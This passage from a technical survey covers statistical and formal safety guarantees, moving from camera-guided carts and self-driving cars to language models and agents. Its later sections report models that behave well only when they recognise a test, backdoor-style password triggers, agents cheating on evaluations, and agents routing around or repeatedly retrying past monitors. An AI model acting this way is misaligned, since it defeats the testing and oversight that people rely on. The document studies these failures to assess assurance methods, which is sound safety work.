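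A more serious problem is that the second theorem requires the new environment to fit the intervals in all tiles, but the reported fit is the median over tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data have a very low fit, which would dominate the minimum. A median of 0.78 means half of the tiles have a fit of 0.78 or less. If all 576 tiles had data and their posteriors were independent, the probability that every tile fits would be at most 0.78²⁸⁸, which is below 10⁻³⁰.

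Even the minimum, which the paper calls conservative, can be far higher than the joint probability. If each of 576 independent tiles had a fit of 0.99, the minimum would be 0.99 but the joint probability would be only 0.003. For a joint probability of 0.95, every tile would need a fit of about 0.9999. The median can still work as an alarm that separates familiar from unfamiliar conditions, as it did in the experiment, but it can't serve as the theorem's 1−γ.

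Engineers may not need a good joint fit on every tile, since a run visits only some of them. They could require it on the tiles that runs visit often and put the rest in the outside region. If the probability that a run enters any of those remaining tiles is at most η, the run's failure probability is at most β + η. For future work, the paper similarly suggests concentrating new data on the states that matter most for the verified result.

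All of these calculations also assume that camera errors at successive steps are independent once the true state is known. Suppose the cart's camera misses an obstacle with probability at most 0.05 from six metres and 0.03 from four metres. If the misses are independent, the probability of both is at most 0.0015. But low sun could cause both misses, in which case the probability could be as high as 0.03, or 20 times the model's figure. More images from each tile wouldn't reveal this dependence, because each interval covers only a single step.

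### A more careful model of an obstacle detector

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses two of these gaps for a car with automatic emergency braking. A network classifies each camera image as showing an obstacle or not. The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and estimates the probability of detection in each bin.

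Dividing α by the total number of bins makes the confidence apply to all the intervals at once. The network has only two possible outputs, so neither can be missing from the model.

A confidence interval covers the average detection probability in a bin, but the car may be at a distance where detection is worse than average. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of distance, to all the data and widen each interval in both directions by the amount the curve changes across the bin. In their simulated detector, the detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.50 at 35 metres, so the interval for a bin between those distances would widen by about 0.12 on each side.

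With this widening, the model's range contained the measured success rate at every bin width tested, in both a synthetic experiment and the driving simulator CARLA. Without it, the range contained that rate only when the bins were narrow. In CARLA, the range from an older approach that used observed frequencies without intervals never contained the true value. The ranges were wide for large bins. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs.

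The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. In the synthetic experiment, the true probability follows a logistic curve, which favours the method. A real detector could fail at one distance, for example because of a reflection. A logistic curve over distance can't represent such a dip because it only rises or only falls.

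The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the CARLA data are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the observations as independent. The 181,000 observations came from 500 runs, about 362 from each, and successive images of the same approach look alike.

Scarbro and Mangal's model has a fixed list of states instead of tiles, and their program uses the model during operation to block actions that might be unsafe. They divide the allowed error among all pairs of state and output. They note that this is cautious, and that each pair's limit could be larger if the errors were independent. For 576 errors and an overall limit of 0.05, independence would raise each limit only slightly, from 0.0000868 to 0.0000890.

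| Method | Correction for many intervals | Outputs absent from the data | Variation within a tile or bin | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peper and colleagues | Within each tile only | Left out of the model | No allowance | Bayesian fit, reported as a median |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Across all bins | Both outputs always included | Wider intervals, based on a fitted curve | No check |
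| Scarbro and Mangal | Across all states and outputs | Upper limit above zero | Not needed for a fixed list of states | No separate check |

None of these methods scales easily to systems with many state variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead replaces the camera with a network that generates one image for each state, and it splits tiles only where the result is unclear or too loose. Its guarantee then depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

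### What the proof adds to direct testing

For one starting point and one environment, 1,000 test runs gave a far better bound than the model. Tests can also cover many starting points. Showing with 95% overall confidence that the probability of success is at least 0.69 from each of the 576 tiles would take 26 runs per tile, all without a failure, or about 15,000 runs in total. Each run takes at most 18 steps, so the total would be at most about 270,000 steps, compared with the 115,200 estimates used to build the model. Because the tests would use real runs, their results would also reflect errors that persist from one step to the next.

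An interval model has a larger advantage when the engineers keep changing the system. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change of controller from a change in the camera's behaviour. A new controller changes how often the cart visits each tile, but not what the camera reports there. Test runs with the old controller therefore provide no bound for the new one. The intervals remain valid, so the engineers only need to run the model checker again.

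They could compare 1,000 controllers and keep the best without losing any confidence, because one set of correct intervals covers them all. With direct testing on a shared sample, choosing among that many controllers more than tripled the number of tests needed. This advantage requires intervals that are correct in every tile at once, and therefore the correction that Peper and colleagues omitted.

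The Bayesian check uses only pairs of true and estimated states, not complete runs under the controller's command, so it can be done before the cart drives itself in the cold store. A person could push the cart along the aisles, record the camera's estimates at measured positions, and compare the results with the intervals.

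## When does the bound stop saying anything useful?

In the three-region example, the cart's failure probability was at most 0.0011 per approach. If the cart makes 200 approaches a day, that bound allows about 80 collisions a year. An owner whose cart carries cushions might accept this, but one who will accept only one collision a year needs a failure probability of at most 0.000014, which is about 80 times lower than the bound can establish.

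Whether a bound is useful depends on the failure rate that the cart's owner would accept. If the bound is at or below that rate, it supports using the cart. If it is higher, it doesn't support using the cart, but it doesn't show that the cart is unsafe either, because the true failure probability could still be zero.

The bound and the acceptable rate must also be expressed in the same unit. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that assessors can measure an autonomous vehicle's failures per scenario, trip, mile or hour, and that these measures are not interchangeable. A limit of 0.0011 per approach allows the cart about a 20% chance of at least one collision on a day with 200 approaches.

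### Ultra-high reliability

An often-quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and the system may be one of many on board.

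If a system fails at a constant rate, the zero-failure bound also works in hours. To show that the rate is at most λ per hour, testers need

t ≥ ln(1/δ)/λ

failure-free hours. For λ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05, that is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years. Lowering the confidence to 50% still leaves 79,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considers a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years. The paper then examines two ways to avoid such long tests.

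One approach is to extrapolate from the bugs already found. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this trend, and it reaches the required level after 23 repairs. But later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

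The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the vote fails about once in 10⁸ hours at one run per second. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be hundreds of thousands of times higher. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. But an experiment with less reliable programs can't settle whether very reliable ones fail independently. Showing directly that shared failures are rare enough would take as many hours of testing as the whole system would.

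Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. Engineers discover its reliability after release, from many copies in use. To justify the same confidence before release, an assessor would need strong beliefs about the software before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify such beliefs. If a method has succeeded in each of ten earlier projects and the assessor started with no view of it, the expected chance of success in the next project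 is only 11/12.

Nobody has overturned the arithmetic since, but researchers have worked out how much testing a justified prior belief saves, including confidence from a proof. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

### How far would a car have to drive?

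Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a test fleet would need at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
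| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the car an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for the first figure on deaths, 400 years for the second and 500 years for the third. For crashes, the same fleet would need between one month and three years, so the bound becomes useful much sooner for common, minor failures.

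The largest figures arise because a 20% improvement is hard to detect. Suppose a car causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers. Testers who plan to accept at most one death need about 435 million miles, and this car has a 92% chance of passing their test. The fleet of 100 would still take 20 years to drive that far, but the distance is a small fraction of 11 billion miles.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated what prior confidence adds. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ, before any road test, that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

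ln(19(1−θ)/θ) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰).

The required distance is 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million for θ = 0.1. An assessor at even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. The method therefore reduces the driving required only for assessors who already have good reason to trust the car. Deaths also increase the required distance sharply. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles for θ = 0.9 to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 6 billion under standard priors.

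*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would probably consist of customers' cars. If they were as dangerous as cars driven by humans, about three people would die during the first 275 million miles.

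### The effect of scale

A tolerance that looks strict for one machine can be loose for a service with many users. A cart that makes 200 approaches a day, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per approach, collides about once in 14 years. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each user made one request a week, the same tolerance would allow about 1,200 failures a week, or 62,000 a year. That many failures could be acceptable if each is a clumsy sentence, but hardly if each injures somebody.

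The tolerance should therefore come from the total number of failures that people would accept. If a system has N uses in some period and they accept k expected failures, the tolerance is k/N. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound then requires

n ≈ 3N/k

clean tests. To promise no more than one expected failure, the testers need three times as many tests as the uses they want to cover. For the service above, one failure a week means a tolerance of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.6 billion clean tests, which is three weeks of its entire traffic.

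A busy service also gathers test data quickly. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires about 3 million requests without a failure, and this service would receive that many in 25 minutes. But any failures among them would affect real users, and a person or a program has to judge all 3 million results correctly.

### Related tests count for less

The zero-failure bound assumes independent tests. Suppose the testers run 3,000 wet-floor tests in 300 groups of ten, and each group uses one patch of floor on one afternoon. If one test in a group fails, the others probably fail too. With groups of size g and a correlation r between results in the same group, the usual formula for the effective number of tests is

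n / (1 + (g−1)r).

For g = 10 and r = 0.5, this gives 3,000/5.5, or about 545. The bound on the failure probability in T rises from 0.001 to 0.0055.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it isn't exact for a run without failures. Suppose half of the groups, chosen at random, contain ten copies of one test, and the other half contain ten independent tests. The correlation is again 0.5, but for rare failures, 3,000 clean tests count for about 1,650. The formula's figure of 545 is close to the worst case for this correlation. Testers who don't know the correlation can count each group as one test, as long as the groups are independent. That gives 300 tests and a bound of 0.01.

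*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, and a system may stay among them for a while. An early failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause later ones. The paper models this clustering with two unknown probabilities: that any one run fails, and that a failure is immediately followed by another. The assessor then states a probability that the runs are positively correlated.

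With even a small doubt of this kind, a long clean record can lower confidence in a system. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. Clean tests first raise the worst-case confidence, then lower it. After enough tests, even a good system should have failed at least once, so an unbroken record fits better with a bad system whose tests all had the same result, for example because they were all too easy or the judge missed the failures.

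The decline doesn't occur if the system might have no faults, but the confidence still has a ceiling. If an assessor gives a probability of 0.7 that the system has no faults and 0.1 that the test runs are correlated, the worst-case confidence never rises above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. More tests of the same kind can't raise that ceiling. To raise it, the assessor needs evidence about the tests themselves, such as a record of how the testers drew them.

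### Testing again after a fix

When a test fails, engineers usually repair the system and test it again. Each new version needs fresh tests, and even then the chances of error add up across versions.

If each of ten rounds has a δ of 0.05, the chance that at least one bad version passes can be as high as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A team that reports only the last round would still claim 95% confidence.

The team can repair this by dividing δ among the rounds. With ten rounds planned, each gets 0.005, which raises the number of clean tests per round from 2,995 to 5,296. If the team doesn't know how many rounds it will need, it can give round k a share of

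δ/(k(k+1)),

because these shares add up to at most δ however many rounds there are. The first round then needs 3,688 clean tests and the tenth 7,693. Rounds that fail usually end early, at the first failure.

Within a single round, testers can check a clean record as often as they like without lowering the confidence level. If the true failure probability is p, the zero-failure bound is wrong only once the number of clean tests exceeds ln(1/δ)/p, and the chance of reaching that point without a failure is at most δ. This argument no longer holds if testers see a failure and continue with the same version.

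A sequential test lets the testers continue after a failure. They keep a score that starts at 1. For a tolerance of 0.001, they can multiply it by 0.9998/0.999 after each pass and by 0.2 after each failure, and accept the system when the score reaches 1/δ = 20. If p is 0.001 or more, the expected score never grows, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A system that never fails needs 3,743 tests instead of 2,995, and each failure adds about 2,010. The cart with p = 0.0002, which had only a 55% chance of passing the zero-failure test, is certain to pass this one eventually, after about 6,300 tests on average. After a repair, the score goes back to 1 and the new version needs its own share of δ.

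Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the fault could make the system. To avoid discarding all the old evidence, Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, an assessor who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles with the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs around 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar limit on the value of old evidence when vehicles move to a new setting. With 200 clean scenarios from the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised the confidence only from 0.844 to 0.899, and the gain was levelling off.

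Formal verification can give a bound for a repaired system without new tests. Suppose a proof shows that the old and new versions behave identically except on a set of inputs with probability w. Then the new failure probability is at most the old one plus w. If the old version failed once in a plan of 4,740 tests that allowed one failure, its bound is 0.001. With w = 0.0001, the bound for the repaired version is 0.0011. This requires a reliable value for w.

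### Faster tests, staged release and comparisons

Butler and Finelli show when faster testing can solve the problem of long test times. The expected time until the first failure is the time per test multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the allowed failure probability. If that probability is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 16 days for one that receives one a month. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the expected time is at least 1.14 million years, no shorter than with real-time testing. The tester must also check each answer, which can take longer than running the test.

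Ten thousand simulators running in parallel, each 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 × 10⁹ simulated hours in less than two weeks. But showing that they miss real failures no more than once in 10⁹ hours would again take 3 × 10⁹ real hours. Importance sampling depends on the simulator in the same way. DNV argues that a conditional bound is still valuable if its assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge.

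Another response is to release the system to a few users and expand as evidence accumulates. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem that motivates this approach, in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Kalra and Paddock also recommend pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as results come in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version, "confidence bootstrapping", in which Bishop and colleagues tie each stage to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation.

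Suppose the owner of a staged release accepts one expected failure per stage. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.001, so the first stage can include 1,000 uses. If they are all clean, the total number of clean tests and uses is 4,000, and the next stage can include about 1,330 uses. Each clean stage increases the total by a third, so after 25 stages it is about 4 million and the bound is below 10⁻⁶. The version and its conditions must stay the same throughout, and monitoring must detect every failure. The scheme is a poor choice when one failure would be catastrophic, because even the first stage allows one expected failure.

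Tests that give too weak a bound to approve a system may still be enough to choose the better of two. Suppose controllers A and B run on the same 3,000 inputs. Only A fails on 15 inputs, only B fails on 3, and both pass on the rest. If they were equally good, the probability of a split at least this favourable to B would be about 0.4%. But the 95% upper confidence bound on B's failure probability is 0.0026, which is too high for an owner who needs 0.001. Comparing two published bounds is less reliable, because equally good systems may have a bound of 0.001 from 3,000 clean tests and one of 0.01 from 300.

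### Which term to reduce

Adding tests to T helps only when the sampling term is the largest. The table lists the terms and factors that can make the bound too weak to be useful.

| Term or factor | What makes it dominate | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the proof, P(V)·p_V | An unchecked specification or model, with no tests in V | A few hundred tests in V, a second proof tool, a simpler component to prove |
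| Sampling term, P(T)·u | Few tests, related tests, or a target far below 3/n | More independent tests inside T, a proof that covers more of T |
| Estimator error, e or α | A loose uniform bound, or a surrogate that is right only on most inputs | Knowledge of the system's structure, real tests in place of the surrogate |
| Missed failures, 1/(1−m) | A judge that can't detect one kind of failure | Another way to find failures, a new measurement of m after each change |
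| Change of distribution, d or Λ | New conditions, or rare inputs that become common | Tests in the new conditions, a proof that holds whatever the frequencies |
| Outside mass, η | Inputs that the testers can't reproduce | A wider proof, better test facilities, a detector with a working fallback |
| Confidence, δ | Many versions, repairs or candidate systems | Fresh tests, a planned division of δ, a sequential test |
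| Number of uses or steps, N | A large service or a long run | A staged release, a safe state that the system can reach and stay in |

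## Can language models and agents be given such a guarantee?

Researchers can give a PAC safety guarantee for a language model if they first specify a distribution of prompts and a mechanical test for bad answers. They have produced several such guarantees, but none covers a chatbot or an agent in open use, where most of the assumptions behind these guarantees are much harder to defend.

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, so for the failure probability p, an input is a prompt together with one random draw of the answer. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a program or sending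 an email, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

### The assumptions that are hardest to meet

General-purpose models have no agreed deployment distribution. People use them for homework, contracts and code, and the mix changes whenever someone builds a new product on one. A limit on the error rate established on one kind of question may not hold on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that state how confident they are and leave a question to a person when their confidence is below a threshold. It chose thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, to keep the error rate at or below 20%, and then applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Without recalibration, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

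Some users also search for failures. Suppose ordinary requests fail with probability at most 0.001, but 1% of requests come from people who want a harmful answer and succeed half the time. The overall failure probability is then up to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, and most of it comes from the attackers. Their share can rise overnight if somebody publishes a method that works. An attacker can also repeat a prompt. If each try has a 0.001 chance of failure, 2,995 tries give an attacker a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the same chance a tester would have.

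An automated judge usually has to decide which answers are harmful, and the harmful answers it misses weaken the bound, as misses do for the cart. Agents can also cheat. Kang and Kim note that in the July 2026 test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, most agents had obtained their solutions by cheating, so a count of completed tasks would have included cheating as success.

Proof helps less with language models than with the cart. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. Without a proof about the model, the verified region V is empty, and the claim depends entirely on sampling.

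### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

The standard certificate makes the distribution of prompts part of the claim. In the method *Lumos* (2025) describes, testers specify a distribution, draw N prompts from it independently, count the acceptable responses and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. For example, if 299 prompts drawn from a distribution designed to elicit harm all get safe answers, the probability of a safe answer under that distribution is at least 0.99, with 95% confidence. Chaudhary, Singh and various co-authors have applied statistical certificates to bias, reading comprehension, long conversations and agents' choice of tools.

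*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds a deterministic step for each prompt. The tool reads the model's token probabilities and builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program checks each finished answer. Suppose the finished answers that pass have a total probability of 0.63 and those that fail, 0.10. The remaining 0.27 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.63 and 0.90. These limits hold without any δ, no matter when the tool stops.

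The researchers call a prompt risky if the chance of a bad answer is above 10%, and safe otherwise. The results below are for toxic language, with 300 prompts per model and answers of at most 32 tokens.

| Model | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |
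| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |

The tool is much better at certifying risk than safety. Even for Qwen3-4B, it can only bound the average probability of a toxic answer between 0.09 and 0.32. This range is wide partly because the tool takes a shortcut and keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. If each step leaves 1% of the probability unexplored, the tool can no longer return a "safe" verdict after 11 steps, and after 32 steps 28% of the probability is undecided.

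To extend the verdicts beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as a random sample and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that their tool certifies as risky. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test are risky, meaning the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection more than one time in ten. The paper's introduction gives this 42% figure for all tasks, but its results for toxic language give only 14% for Qwen3-4B.

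The prompts pair 50 basic requests (32 for the code task) with 100 to 200 hostile instructions each, so the distribution contains at most 10,000 prompts. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, the tool could check all of them in about 14 hours, and the claim would need no confidence level. The claim would still cover only these prompts, weighted equally.

Wadhwa and colleagues report up to 7.6 times as many risky verdicts as a sampling method with the same budget. That method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it samples, without using how often bad answers occur. Ordinary statistics would do much better. After four bad answers in ten random draws, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a bad answer is above 10%, and after 29 clean draws, that it is at most 10%. The tool's deterministic limits have an advantage when there are many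 prompts, because they need no correction. To be 95% sure of 300 such safe verdicts at once, a tester using random draws needs 83 clean draws per prompt instead of 29.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A service with a billion users needs failure probabilities far lower than testing a few thousand prompts can establish. Several groups have tried to estimate such probabilities from smaller samples, and each method depends on an assumption about unseen cases.

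*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods on small models with a formally specified input distribution. One is importance sampling. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to the extreme scores that would produce the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling can still miss a whole kind of failure, and the other method fails if the extreme scores don't follow the fitted distribution.

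In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This estimate can be informative even when the prompt's answer is harmless. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above p falls linearly with −ln(−ln p). In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.002, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about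 0.017.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts can work across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. This is useful evidence about how some failures grow with scale, but it isn't a bound. If a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a secret password and behaves normally otherwise, the highest values among ordinary prompts don't reveal the problem. The trend would jump suddenly away from the straight line, and no confidence level accounts for that jump.

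*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids extrapolation but gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling of a well-trained model typically gives a lower bound of zero, because no harmful answer appears. Its method steers generation towards harmful answers and obtains a higher bound that is still rigorous. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe for a given prompt, but even one close to zero can't prove that the model is safe.

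### A model that recognises tests

All of these methods assume that the model treats the same request the same way in testing and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that believing they are being tested makes models act covertly less often.

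Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well on those. If the unrecognised tests are representative of real use, this has the same effect as a judge that misses a share a of failures, so an upper limit u from the tests gives

p ≤ u/(1−a).

At a = 0.206, a bound of 0.001 rises only to 0.00126.

The small correction at 20.6% is misleading, though. Researchers often measure awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. The tests it recognises may also be the ones that matter most. A staged opportunity to steal a password looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does. If the model recognises every test of that kind and few others, the overall share of recognised tests could be small even though the tests provide no evidence about whether the model would steal.

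Running more tests with the same telltale signs can't distinguish a model that never steals from one that steals only when the input has no sign of a test, because both would pass. Inputs without those signs have zero probability in the tests, so the ratio Λ used for changed distributions has no finite value. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying logged requests, but they then have to show that the model can't distinguish the tests from real use.

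Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its final answer is safe either. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two reasoning models that draft code before giving a final answer. When the draft met the security rules, the final answer was still certified risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other.

Evidence about how developers built the model could support a claim that tests alone can't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that many of these cases base their claim of safety on the developer finding no problems just before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only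 one part of the argument. Their point resembles the argument for a high θ, the prior probability that a system has no fault, and it has the same difficulty, because nobody has a record of earlier models that turned out to be free of faults.

### Proofs about the software around an agent

Engineers can leave the model unverified and prove properties of the software that carries out its actions. For example, they could prove that no sequence of commands from an agent can change the payroll file without a person's approval. That proof would hold for every possible output, so it wouldn't matter whether the model is honest or recognises tests. Verified software of this kind exists, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, which has a full formal proof, although the proof took a great deal of expert labour.

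The proof must cover every route to the payroll file. Kang and Kim explain that a sandbox works as a monitor, so it blocks a forbidden step only if that step passes through it. If engineers can list all the routes, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real system. The proof also doesn't cover harm through permitted actions, such as a fraudulent email sent by an agent that is allowed to send emails.

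Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety for agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. The first obstacle is getting the specification right. On one benchmark, language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. An assessor who relied on such a translation without checking it could hardly assign a θ above one third, even if every later proof were perfect.

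Monitoring during operation is the most mature method in the review. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, or less than a factor of three. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Monitors also quickly become less effective when agents try repeatedly. If a monitor blocks each attempt independently with probability 0.94, an agent that tries ten times has a 46% chance of getting through at least once.

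These figures may change considerably. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each is based on one or two studies in narrow settings.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from the surrounding software to the effects that an AI system has on the world. The approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The method for camera-guided controllers is a small example, with an interval model as the world model, a safety property as the specification and a model checker as the verifier.

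The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 uses a learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
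- Level 4 uses models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, started a programme based on this idea. Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* why evaluations aren't enough. An evaluation uses a finite set of prompts, and finding no problems with those gives little confidence about prompts of a different kind. Users can also build software that calls the model repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone can test. The programme therefore aims for a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family.

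This is stronger than a PAC claim, which limits only the average failure rate. A system that always fails under one condition in 1,000 meets an average limit of ε = 0.001 but not the same limit for every condition. But Dalrymple somewhat understates what testing can do. If the prompts are a random sample from real use, a test with no failures supports a limit on the failure rate for prompts outside the sample.

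Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal tools to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If the causes add up, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

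Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, a verifier would have to simulate a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. A guarantee against misinformation would require a model of the people who read it. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

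The best answer to Dickson is that a safe model can be imprecise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written on behalf of its own authors and not of everyone behind the proposal, distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that says only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a verifier could check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence that might. It wouldn't need to simulate a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This simpler check also supports a narrower safety claim, because a sequence that can't enter a cell in this way could still encode a poison.

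The reply also rejects the choice between complete certainty and a rough estimate. It lists three kinds of guarantee:

- a proof that a statement is true
- a proven limit on a probability, which corresponds to levels 8 and 9 on the proposal's scale of guarantees
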